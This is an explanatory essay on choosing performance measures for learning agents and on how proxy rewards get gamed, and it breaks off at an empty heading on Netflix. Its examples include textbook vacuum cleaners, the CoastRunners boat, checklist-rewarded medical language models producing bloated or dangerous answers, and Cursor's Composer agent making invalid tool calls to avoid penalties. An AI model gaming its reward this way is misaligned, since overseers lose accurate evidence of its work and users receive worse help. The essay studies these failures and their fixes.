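# Choosing a performance measure for a learning agent, and why proxy measures get gamed

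## What a performance measure is and what a learning agent does with it

A performance measure is the standard a designer uses to judge how well an artificial agent has done its job. Choosing this standard becomes a practical problem when the agent learns, because a learning agent changes its behaviour to raise whatever number it receives as feedback. If that number can rise without the job getting done, training will often raise it that way. Researchers have recorded this pattern in simulated robots, game-playing programs and language models, and usually call it reward hacking or specification gaming.

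### The terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from a widely used textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of its first edition (Russell and Norvig, 1995), defines an agent as anything that takes in information through sensors and acts on its surroundings, which are called the environment. A robot vacuum cleaner is an agent, and so is a program that reads messages and writes replies. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A policy is like a very long table that lists an action for every history of things the agent might have sensed, and training changes the actions listed.

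The performance measure scores what happens in the environment. In the third edition of *Intelligent Agents*, it scores the whole sequence of states that the environment passes through while the agent acts. The designer chooses the measure and applies it from outside the agent. An agent can do very well by a measure that isn't in its program. Russell and Norvig give the example of a calculator's square-root routine.

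Reward is the number a learning agent receives in training, and training adjusts the agent's policy to increase the total. The third edition's automated taxi shows how reward can differ from the performance measure. The designer's measure for the taxi covers safety, speed, legality, comfort and profit. The taxi has no sensor for comfort, but it can register tips, and badly shaken passengers leave none. If lost tips count against it, the taxi can learn to drive gently. But if passengers who are late for a flight tip well for speeding, a taxi trained on tips would learn to speed. Its reward would rise while its performance by the designer's measure fell.

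The tip here is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the real job. The real job is the outcome the designer wants, whether or not anyone can measure it; papers often call it the true objective or true reward. The textbook's list of example agents has measures of both kinds. The measure for a medical diagnosis system includes the patient's health, which is the outcome itself, while the measure for an English tutor is the student's test score, which is a proxy. Gaming means raising the proxy without doing the real job. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI laboratory DeepMind, compares it to a student getting good homework marks by copying someone else's answers.

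So a designer can go wrong by choosing a measure that misses the real job, or by choosing a sound measure and then training on a reward that departs from it. If the same number serves as both the measure and the reward, the score that training pushes up is also the only evidence of how well the training went.

### Two squares of floor and ten steps

The textbook's example is a vacuum cleaner whose designer measures it by the amount of dirt it cleans up in a shift. The cleaner can raise that amount by dumping the dirt back on the floor and sucking it up again.

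A small example shows how large the problem is. The floor has two squares, A and B, with one unit of dirt on each. The cleaner starts on A, and at each of ten steps it can suck up one unit, move to the other square, dump one unit on its current square, or wait. The table compares a cleaner that never dumps dirt with one that does, and gives the number of clean squares at the end of each step.

| Step | Honest cleaner | Clean squares | Dumping cleaner | Clean squares |
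|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | suck | 1 | suck | 1 |
| 2 | move | 1 | dump | 0 |
| 3 | suck | 2 | suck | 1 |
| 4 | wait | 2 | dump | 0 |
| 5 | wait | 2 | suck | 1 |
| 6 | wait | 2 | dump | 0 |
| 7 | wait | 2 | suck | 1 |
| 8 | wait | 2 | dump | 0 |
| 9 | wait | 2 | suck | 1 |
| 10 | wait | 2 | dump | 0 |
| **Total** | **2 units collected** | **18** | **5 units collected** | **5** |

The dumping cleaner collects more dirt than the honest one, 5 units to 2, although it never visits square B, but it scores only 5 on clean squares to the honest cleaner's 18. Both gaps widen with time. Over an even number of steps *T*, the honest cleaner still collects 2 units and the dumping one collects *T*/2, while their clean-square totals are 2*T* − 2 and *T*/2. In a shift of 100 steps, the honest cleaner collects 2 units and scores 198 on clean squares, while the dumping cleaner gets 50 on both measures.

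This cheat would be easy to catch because the floor is dirty. A less conspicuous policy cleans both squares first, then dumps and re-collects one unit three times, and waits at the last step. It also collects 5 units, the most that any policy can reach under these rules. It leaves the floor clean, so an inspector who came only at the end of the shift would find nothing wrong. It scores 15 on the clean-square count, which is taken at every step.

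In their 1995 edition, Russell and Norvig call the amount of dirt collected a plausible measure, but a footnote objects that a clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning to clean up. The footnote explains that people make this mistake because weighing dirt is easier than judging how clean a floor is. *The Vacuum World*, a simulation posted for a University of Washington course, awards 100 points for each piece of dirt vacuumed up and subtracts one point per step and 1,000 if the cleaner fails to return home. However, its code counts the pieces the cleaner is holding, so dumping dirt and collecting it again would gain nothing. Carrying in fresh dirt would still raise the score if the simulation allowed it.

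### The textbook's two rules

The third edition of *Intelligent Agents* gives designers two rules. The first is to score the states of the environment and leave out the agent's opinion of its own performance, because an agent graded on its own opinion could get full marks by deluding itself. An agent can also earn a misleading score when the designer relies on a sensor that the agent controls. Suppose the cleaner has a camera covering both squares and earns a point at each step for every square where the camera shows no dirt. Covering the lens at the first step earns 20 points, two more than cleaning does, and leaves all the dirt on the floor.

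The second rule is to measure what one wants in the environment rather than how one expects the agent to behave. Counting the dirt a cleaning agent collects breaks this rule because it scores the behavior the designer expects, sucking up dirt. Counting clean squares scores the result and leaves the method to the agent.

A measure can follow the first rule and still fail. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot arm whose designers wanted it to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, which is a fact about the environment, not the agent's opinion. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without any stacking. A fuller specification would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Both conditions are easy to forget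 because people picture a stacked block the right way up.

Counting clean squares still leaves questions open. The textbook's simplest cleaner has no instruction to wait, so it keeps moving between the two squares after both are clean. Over ten steps it scores 18, the same as the cleaner that stands still once both are clean. If the designer subtracts a point for each move, its score falls to 10 and the other cleaner's to 17. The count also gives the same score, 10, to a cleaner that keeps one square clean throughout and one that keeps both clean half the time, and which is better depends on what the owner wants. Timing matters too. Russell and Norvig observe that a measure that stopped after the first hour would favour agents that start fast and then do little.

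### How training finds the loophole

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts and receives rewards, and the training procedure then makes the actions that led to high total reward more likely. This process repeats, often a very large number of times.

Return to the cleaner and give it a reward of 1 for every unit it sucks up. Suppose that the floor is clean and two steps remain. Waiting twice brings nothing. Dumping a unit and sucking it up brings 1. A common method keeps an estimate of the reward that follows each choice, and after every trial moves the estimate part of the way towards what happened:

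new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward that followed − old estimate)

α is a small fraction that sets the speed of learning. Suppose both estimates start at 0 and α is 0.1. The first time the cleaner happens to dump and then suck, the estimate for dumping rises to 0.1. A second trial raises it to 0.19, and with enough trials it approaches 1. The estimate for waiting stays at 0. An agent that usually takes the action with the higher estimate will then usually dump. Dumping earns no reward itself, but it gets credit for the reward that follows, just as a chess program can learn to give up a piece for a later win.

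That calculation doesn't include a clean floor or the designer's wishes, so the agent can game the measure without intending to cheat or knowing what cheating is. Some recent language models do reason in writing about how a test works, but gaming doesn't require that. The agent may first dump dirt by accident. The textbook's general design for a learning agent includes a part that proposes untried actions, because an agent that only repeats its past successes will miss better ones. This exploration can lead the agent to a quicker cleaning route or to dumping dirt.

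Krakovna and colleagues blame the task specification, not the learning algorithm. They add that a strong algorithm finds intricate loopholes that a weak one may miss, so the weak one may end up closer to what the designer intended. The same measure can therefore work well for one agent and fail for a more capable successor.

But an agent can behave surprisingly without gaming its measure. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that astonished experts and proved pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues put that move and the flipped block on one spectrum of unexpected solutions, and say they have no objective way to tell the good ones from the bad. The judgement depends on what the agent was meant to do. AlphaGo was meant to win at Go, and the move helped it win.

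### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a trained agent that behaved in a video game roughly as the hypothetical dumping cleaner does. The game, CoastRunners, is a boat race, and most people would take its aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers trained the agent on the score, assuming that a high score would reflect finishing the race.

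The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored 20 percent higher on average than human players.

The targets have the same role here as the dirt. A boat can finish a race only once, but it can hit a target that keeps coming back for as long as the game runs, so a boat that stays in the lagoon long enough scores more than it could by racing as intended. OpenAI used the game in an internal benchmark to compare learning systems on racing games. The agent would have seemed a better racer than a person if judged by score alone, but anyone watching the boat could see that it had failed.

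### Goodhart's law and four questions

The general form of the problem is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the underlying point about monetary policy in 1975, though the short wording came later. The law is too strong as stated. OpenAI acknowledges that imperfect but easily measured proxies often work well. Dirt collected is a good measure for a cleaner that cannot dump dirt or bring it in, because the cleaner can collect at most 2 units, and only by cleaning the floor.

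Whether a measure fails therefore depends on the details, and four questions cover most of them. The first is what the real job is. The answer should describe the world after the agent has finished, without mentioning the score, such as "both squares are clean" or "the boat is across the finish line".

The exact event or state for which the designer awards a point can differ from the label on the score. In the course simulation, for example, the score is described as dirt vacuumed up, but the code counts dirt held.

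To find the easiest way to raise the count, it helps to imagine an agent with plenty of time and no notion of the job, and to work out what it would have to do to earn each further point. A cleaner rewarded for each unit of dirt it collects can keep earning after step three, when the original dirt is gone, by dumping dirt and collecting it again, which yields another unit every two steps until the shift ends.

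The score rises whether the agent does the job or games the measure, so people need other evidence to notice the failure, such as a visit to the floor in the middle of the shift or a recording of the race.

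## Ticks on a checklist as the reward for a language model

A language model writes text in reply to a message, called a prompt. If the prompt is an arithmetic problem or a programming task, a program can check the reply, and training can use the result as the reward. No program can check whether a reply to a parent's medical question gives good advice. For prompts like that, developers often write a checklist, which papers call a rubric, and have a second language model tick the items that the reply meets. The reward is the weighted share of items ticked. The ticks are a proxy for how well the reply answers the person who asked.

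### How ticks become a reward

Papers call the second model the judge or the verifier. For each item it returns a mark *s*, which is 1 if the reply meets the item and 0 if it doesn't. Each item also has a weight *w*. For a checklist of *m* items,

reward = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*s*ₘ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₘ)

The reward runs from 0 to 1. Some checklists also include things a reply shouldn't do, and doing them lowers the score. In a common set-up, the policy writes several replies to the same prompt, and the training procedure makes replies that score above the group's average more likely.

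Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, explain why a developer would use a checklist as the reward. One alternative is a reward model, which learns from people's choices to predict which reply they would prefer, but the standard it learns can be arbitrary and easy to game. Another is to ask a judge for a single overall grade, which leaves the judge to decide what matters. In one of their examples, a judge grading this way gave both a correct Spanish translation and a string of fragments from several languages 100 out of 100. With checklist items to grade against, the judge gave the two replies 95.2 and 0.

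Researchers trained a small open model on checklist scores, and it improved on all five benchmarks they used. No other kind of feedback they compared did that. On one benchmark, the share of replies that met every constraint in the instructions rose from 71.4 to 75.3 percent. The scoring was finer than plain ticks. A judge graded each item 25 times from 0 to 100, the researchers averaged the grades, and for some items they added the result of a small program.

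Even so, they found early on that the model sometimes gamed the reward by writing an overview of the answer instead of the answer. They then added an item to every checklist, at the maximum weight, requiring the reply to address the request directly, without excess, and in a suitable tone. Their definition of a checklist also says that a reply is acceptable only if it meets every item, but their reward is a weighted average, so a reply can miss an item and still score well.

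### A dangerous answer that scores 0.8

Suppose someone writes that they have crushing chest pain that has spread to their left arm. The checklist has five items of equal weight, and the model has written two replies.

| Item | Long reply | Short reply |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | no | yes |
| Says this could be a heart attack | yes | yes |
| Tells the user to sit down and rest | yes | yes |
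| Lists other possible causes | yes | no |
| Describes the tests a hospital may run | yes | no |
| **Score** | **0.8** | **0.6** |

The long reply could lead someone having a heart attack to rest at home. It still scores higher, so training that compares these two replies will make replies like it more likely.

Giving the ambulance item more weight can fix this, but it gets harder as the checklist grows. With a weight of 3, the long reply scores 4/7, or 0.57, and the short one 5/7, or 0.71. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the medical checklists in a collection called RubricHub have about 30 items on average. If the long reply met the other 29 items and the short reply still met only its three, the ambulance item would need a weight above 27 for the short reply to score higher.

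### Ticks that stronger judges reject

A checklist score can rise without the answers getting better, either because the judge ticks items that the reply doesn't meet or because the reply meets the items but is still bad. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two causes separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts, using checklists from RubricHub. Some runs used a weak, cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also marked the replies against the same checklists but played no part in training. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical checklist items and 76 percent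 of science items. The strong judge agreed on 92 percent in both subjects.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share, by weight, of items newly ticked by the training judge since the last check that all three panel members rejected. Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. The true share of false ticks is probably higher in each case, because a tick counted as false only if the whole panel rejected it.

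So although the judge agreed with the panel on five out of six medical items before training, most of the new ticks it went on to give were false, because training had moved the replies towards ones it ticked by mistake. The damage also showed on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. When the model was trained with the weak judge, its HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. With the strong judge, it finished at 0.316.

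The researchers had a language model explain each of 53,447 false ticks, and the explanations fell into three kinds:

- The item asks for several things and the reply supplies only some of them (36.0 percent). An item might require the reply to recommend an ambulance and say why driving is unsafe, and get its tick for the recommendation alone.
- The judge infers something that the reply never states (34.6 percent). A warning about heart attacks might earn the tick for telling the user to call an ambulance.
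- The judge accepts a related idea, or merely the right topic, in place of the precise claim (29.4 percent). "See a doctor soon" might pass for "call an ambulance now".

The weak judge gave about seven times as many false ticks as the strong one, but the kinds of mistake behind them occurred in nearly the same proportions. A better judge therefore seems to make the same kinds of mistake less often. A larger policy didn't help, since the medical runs with 14 and 32 billion parameters under the weak judge also started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

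### Correct ticks on a worse answer

To check whether the strong judge had solved the problem, Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the medical model trained under it with the base policy, the same model before this training. Panel members preferred the trained model's reply on 85.8 percent of prompts when they saw the checklist, but preferred the base policy's reply on 78.4 percent when they did not.

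On the panel's scale of 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The overall rating dropped from 4.91 to 3.89. Replies had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

Under the instructions for this comparison, judges had to count false claims and mark down a reply that listed many things and got several wrong, which put long replies at a disadvantage. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but a judge with other instructions might have rated the trained model higher. On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell by only 0.24.

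The researchers attribute this to checklists that mostly reward a reply for what it contains. They sorted 12,956 items and found that 90.2 percent of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6 percent depended on the reply being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of "contains" items the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of the others it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it can be bloated or subtly wrong. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence for their explanation is correlational, and they ran each configuration only once.

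### Equal pay for unequal work

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the same reversal but attributes it mostly to adding up the ticks. Its researchers trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on RubricHub checklists and scored their medical replies in two ways. Coverage is the HealthBench score on criteria written for each prompt, the kind of checklist the models trained on. Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's consensus criteria, which physicians wrote to judge whether a reply gets the decision right for the user. The researchers held these criteria out of training.

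Averaged over three training runs, the smaller model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 and its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its replies grew to about four times their earlier length. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which was that advice to seek emergency care not be verbose or unclear.

The size of the fall depends on which model marks the replies. It was 28.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the main judge, 19.3 with GPT-5.6-luna, and 8.2 with a judge from the same family as the one used in training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's marks match physicians' marks nearly as well as physicians' marks match one another (0.62 against 0.65 on the benchmark's scale), so we can be fairly confident that scores fell. But none of the 2026 papers discussed here reports physicians grading the trained models' replies,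 and the largest model trained in any of them had 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

The paper bases its argument about the cause on the reward formula. If the model meets item *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, its average reward is the weighted sum of these probabilities divided by the total weight. Raising any one probability by 0.1 therefore adds 0.1 times that item's share of the weight, however hard the item is. On the chest-pain checklist, this adds 0.02 for every item. Deciding that a patient needs an ambulance takes clinical reasoning that a small model does unreliably, but it can already write a reminder to rest or drink water. Both items add the same reward, so the model can raise its score most easily by meeting the simpler ones. The researchers present this as an argument about what the reward favours, not a proof of what training will do.

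### Testing the reward by editing answers

A designer can check the argument's prediction before training anything. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them in specific ways and scored them again. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about 1 point on a 100-point scale, which roughly indicates the noise in the scoring.

Naming a concrete item from the checklist, without analysing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending a needless, high-risk test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9. So a model that dropped the key advice and named one more condition would probably score several points higher. The trained models' long replies are consistent with that incentive.

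The test predicted results in other subjects less well. Naming an item added 2.4 points in general dialogue and had no detectable effect in writing or science, which is consistent with medicine having the worst collapse. But adding relevant, unrequested material raised scores in every subject, by 18.9 points in writing. On a separate set of criteria used across all four subjects, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers suggest that the writing models may work new material into the text instead of appending it, although they can't fully explain the rise.

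### What else could have caused the fall

Halving the maximum length, an obvious fix to try, made replies 42 percent shorter but raised appropriateness only from 26.0 to 27.1. When the researchers instead tripled the weight of critical items and gave no weight to formatting and duplicate items, appropriateness was 25.3. This agrees with the arithmetic for a 30-item checklist, where a weight of 3 is far too small.

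They also tried a KL penalty, a common safeguard that penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. A small penalty reduced coverage and left appropriateness about the same. A large one brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but coverage reached only 28.4, so the model had mostly stopped learning.

In the most informative control, the researchers used no reward and trained the model to imitate example replies from RubricHub, each the best of six by checklist score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, well above the untrained model's score. Using a checklist to choose among finished replies evidently didn't do the harm that training on the score did. Imitation also beat the paper's own repair on appropriateness and roughly matched it on coverage, but it lost 5.7 points on a medical exam where the repair lost almost nothing.

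### Groups of items that must all hold

The fix, called ProRubric, sorts the items into two to five groups. A reply earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every item in the group. If the first three chest-pain items form a group about urgent action and the last two form a group about explanation, the long reply fails the urgent-action group and scores 0.4, while the short reply scores 0.6.

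Grouping changes how much each item adds to the score. Adding the ambulance advice to the long reply would raise its score by 0.2 under the plain sum, but by 0.6 under grouping, because it completes the urgent group. Under grouping, mentioning a heart attack adds nothing if the ambulance advice is missing. In general, if the items are independent, the gain from improving one item is its group's share of the weight multiplied by the probability that the reply meets all the others in the group.

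A language model also rewrites each group as a short description that ends in a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's points. For a user with neck and stomach pain after a car crash, the emergency group loses its points if the reply presents the situation as non-urgent. In the editing test, the needless risky test now lowered the score by 5.8 points, and naming an item earned 2.2 points instead of 7.3. Deleting the key advice still lowered the score by only 2.2 points.

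The table gives the main results for the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of items | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, plus one item on staying in scope | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One grade for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
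| Rewritten groups, plus the item on scope | 43.1 | 35.3 |

The strict rule doesn't seem to be essential. A version that gave partial credit for each group reached 36.3, and a judge that read the whole checklist and returned one grade from 1 to 10 did as well as the full repair. In these versions, no item earns points by itself. Putting all the items into a single group reached 36.9 but lowered coverage to 33.5. In about two thirds of cases, all the replies to a prompt then got the same reward, so the training procedure had nothing to compare.

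All the repaired versions remain well below the untrained model on appropriateness. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the remaining gap to adding up points across groups, which means that extra material still raises the score. Replies still run to 9,800 characters. In the car-crash checklist, the emergency group has a weight of 59 and the other three groups have weights of 118, 36 and 20, so a reply that failed the emergency group and met the other three would still score 174/233, or 0.75.

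### Missing items or the wrong sum

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to what the checklists leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the later paper, attributes it to adding the items into one score. The later paper has stronger evidence because its researchers changed one thing at a time. Grouping the medical items without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, a gain that missing items can't explain.

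But that is about a third of the loss, and another of the paper's experiments supports the rival explanation. Adding a single item to the plain sum recovered 8.2 points. The item required the reply to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the asker, and it closely resembles the one that Viswanathan and colleagues had added to their checklists a year earlier. The paper's method leaves it out because it covers nearly the same things as the physician criteria. That is a fair reason not to claim credit for the gain, but the overlap also means that the original checklists lacked something important. Of the trained models in the table, the one rewarded using both this item and the rewritten groups had the highest appropriateness, 43.1, so a designer who trains on a checklist has reason to use both.

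The sum explains less in science, where grouping or rewriting the items one by one recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for the full repair. False ticks may also account for part of the medical loss. The share of physician criteria that a judge from the training judge's family ticked but DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected rose from 27.5 percent before training to about 45 percent after.

### Dropping items at random

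Yang and colleagues keep the same items and still sum them, but at each training step they remove a random part of the checklist, usually 30 or 50 percent, and compute the reward from the rest. All the replies to a prompt are scored on the same shortened list, so their scores remain comparable. The idea is that a trick for earning one particular tick will raise the reward only some of the time, while a reply that is better in many ways will score well on almost any selection. On average, though, every item keeps its share of the reward, so easy items still count as much as hard ones.

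Near-duplicate items weaken the method. If two items cover the same requirement and each has a 50 percent chance of removal, both are removed only 25 percent of the time. The researchers therefore tested a version that removes similar items together.

They trained models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade replies to prompts outside the training set. For the largest model, removing half the items raised the average late-training score from 28.2 to 30.1 percent in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 percent in science. Peak scores changed little, but scores declined more slowly afterwards. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout.

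The science results are encouraging, but the medical gains are small enough to be luck. The largest gain, 3.0 points, came from the 4-billion-parameter model, in the only setting where the researchers ran dropout twice. One run scored 26.2 and the other 23.1, while the model trained on the full checklist scored 23.2.

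## Recommendations followed as the measure for coding assistants and recommenders

Users can judge a system that makes recommendations through their own choices, so it doesn't need a separate judge as a checklist does. A programmer accepts a suggested line of code or ignores it, and a shopper clicks on a suggested product or scrolls past. Companies can cheaply record huge numbers of these choices and calculate the acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that people follow. The system's real job is usually something else, such as getting working software finished sooner or finding the shopper a product they would have missed, even though the acceptance rate seems like a fair measure of how good the recommendations are.

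### Cursor Tab and the 25 percent threshold

Cursor is a code editor with built-in language models. One of these, Tab, predicts the programmer's next action whenever they type a character or move the cursor, and it handles over 400 million requests a day. The editor may show the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how the company trained the model using data on whether programmers accepted its suggestions.

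A wrong suggestion interrupts the programmer, and sometimes nobody could guess what they will do next, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. Cursor built this choice into the reward. In the simplified version that Jain gives, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and silence earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

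0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The average reward for showing a suggestion is greater than 0, the reward for showing nothing, only when *p*, the chance of acceptance, is above 0.25. Training therefore favours showing a suggestion above that threshold and showing nothing below it. A designer who wanted a different threshold *t* could set the reward to 1 − *t* for an acceptance and −*t* for a rejection, which makes the average *p* − *t*.

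The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the old one and had a 28 percent higher accept rate. If the 28 percent is relative to the old rate, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Suppose programmers used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions. They would now see 79 and still accept about 30, and rejections would fall from 70 to about 49. The total reward under the simple formula would rise from 5.0 to 10.6, almost entirely because the model made fewer unwanted suggestions.

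Programmers benefit from fewer interruptions, but neither of Cursor's two figures shows whether they finished their work sooner, whether the accepted code was correct, or how much of it they later deleted.

### A closing bracket and a whole function

The average reward *p* − 0.25 depends only on how likely the programmer is to accept. The table applies it to three invented suggestions.

| Suggestion | Chance of acceptance | Average reward |
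|---|---|---|
| A closing bracket | 95% | 0.70 |
| A ten-line function that would save several minutes | 40% | 0.15 |
| A fix for a subtle bug, which looks wrong at first sight | 20% | −0.05 |

The bracket saves only one keystroke but scores more than four times as high as the function. The bug fix might be worth more to the programmer than either, but the model would score higher by not suggesting it. A model could also raise its total by splitting long suggestions into pieces. If programmers accepted each line of the function 95 percent of the time when it was shown alone, the ten lines would score 7.0 in total, compared with 0.15 for the function shown whole.

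Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping to another place in the code and suggesting more there. Counting size should reduce the advantage of trivial suggestions, although Jain doesn't give the formula. But size is also a proxy, since ten lines that do the same thing as three are larger without being more useful. A reward that grows with length could therefore favour long-winded code if programmers accept it about as often as concise code.

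### How Composer avoided bad scores

Cursor later also used users' reactions to train Composer, its coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code on request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al., 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects reactions to the current version, turns them into rewards, updates the model, checks it on test tasks and releases it. The paper also discloses two cases of gaming.

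One exploit involved tool calls, the structured requests through which Composer opens a file or runs a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it would probably fail, so it never received a negative reward for them.

Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure scores −1. On a task that the agent completes 30 percent of the time, a real attempt scores −0.4 on average, while a discarded attempt scores 0. Tab learns to stay silent by similar arithmetic, but Cursor intended Tab to have that option. Cursor fixed the problem with discarded attempts by counting broken calls as negative examples.

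In the other case, Composer learned to ask the user a clarifying question when an edit was risky, because part of its reward came from the edits it made and it got no penalty for code it didn't write. This was harder to recognise because asking is often right. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a good reward would make asking the worse choice when the request is clear. A quirk in the reward function prevented this, and without a correction the share of replies containing edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function, but the post doesn't describe the change.

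### Are real users harder to fool than a benchmark?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live users gives a model more to exploit, because any step between collecting the data and computing the reward can contain a mistake. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulated test gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving. They add that if the reward accurately captures what users want, raising it must make the model better.

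Their own two cases don't support this very well. A user whose request ended in a broken tool call presumably noticed, but Cursor's software discarded the example before it could affect the reward. A needless question could annoy a user without lowering the part of the reward that came from edits. Composer didn't need to fool anyone in either case, because the users' displeasure didn't affect the reward.

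The argument is stronger as a claim about detection. Live use gave Cursor a record of what the agent did for real people, which makes a fall in the rate of edits easy to see. But someone has to be watching the right number, and the argument depends on the reward already capturing the real job, which is the difficult part.

Cursor also compared versions of Composer on live users. The share of Composer's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. An edit's survival is a better sign of quality than its acceptance, because users often remove bad code after accepting it. In its post, Cursor doesn't say whether these two signals were also used in the reward. If they were, they are weaker evidence of improvement, because training would have optimized them directly.

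### Clicks that would have happened anyway

Even a perfect record of which recommendations people followed doesn't show what they would have done without them. The difference between what they did and what they would have done is the recommendations' counterfactual effect. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, give the example of someone who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended winter hat. A shopper who wants warm clothes might well have searched for a hat anyway. The researchers call this a convenience click, because the recommendation saved the shopper some effort but didn't cause the visit to the hat's page.

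The researchers had nine months of browsing records from 2013 and 2014 for 2.1 million people who had agreed to share them. About 30 percent of visits to Amazon product pages came through recommendations. To find out how many of these visits the recommendations had caused, they looked for products whose traffic suddenly jumped to at least five times its usual level while direct visits to the products recommended beside them stayed roughly steady. Steady direct traffic suggests that interest in the recommended products wasn't rising for some other reason.

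Suppose the page for the gloves normally gets 1,000 visits and 120 clicks on recommended products. A mention on television then brings 5,000 extra visits and 150 more clicks on the recommendations. The extra visitors clicked at a rate of 150/5,000, or 3 percent. At that rate, the recommendations would cause 30 clicks in the ordinary 1,000 visits, a quarter of the 120 the site records.

Across more than 4,000 such surges, the researchers estimated a causal click rate of about 3 percent and concluded that at least 75 percent of the recommendation clicks would probably have happened anyway. If the same share holds for all of Amazon's recommendation traffic, recommendations caused about 8 percent of visits rather than 30 percent. In an earlier experiment on a Latin American shopping site, showing recommendations to randomly chosen users raised page views by a similar amount, 5 to 9 percent.

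The 75 percent estimate covers one feature of one site, the "Customers who bought this also bought" list, which isn't personalised, and the data are more than ten years old. Popular products and e-books were over-represented, and people who arrive during a surge may differ from regular shoppers. The study also required steady direct traffic, which tended to select products with less interesting recommendations and would lower the causal rate. Still, the difference between the number of clicks a recommender receives and the number it causes can be large.

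This difference matters more when an agent learns from clicks. Suppose 12 of every 100 shoppers view a hat when the site recommends it, and 10 would view it anyway. For a little-known scarf, the numbers are 5 and 1. Recommending the scarf adds four views and recommending the hat adds only two, but an agent that earns a point per click will learn to recommend the hat because it gets more clicks in total. The easiest way for such an agent to earn points is to recommend what people were already going to view.

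Tab is an extreme case because Cursor trained it to predict the programmer's next action. When the prediction is right, the programmer often gets code close to what they would have typed anyway. Tab's effect is then the typing time saved minus the time spent reading suggestions, and the accept rate measures neither.

### Newer estimates from Netflix

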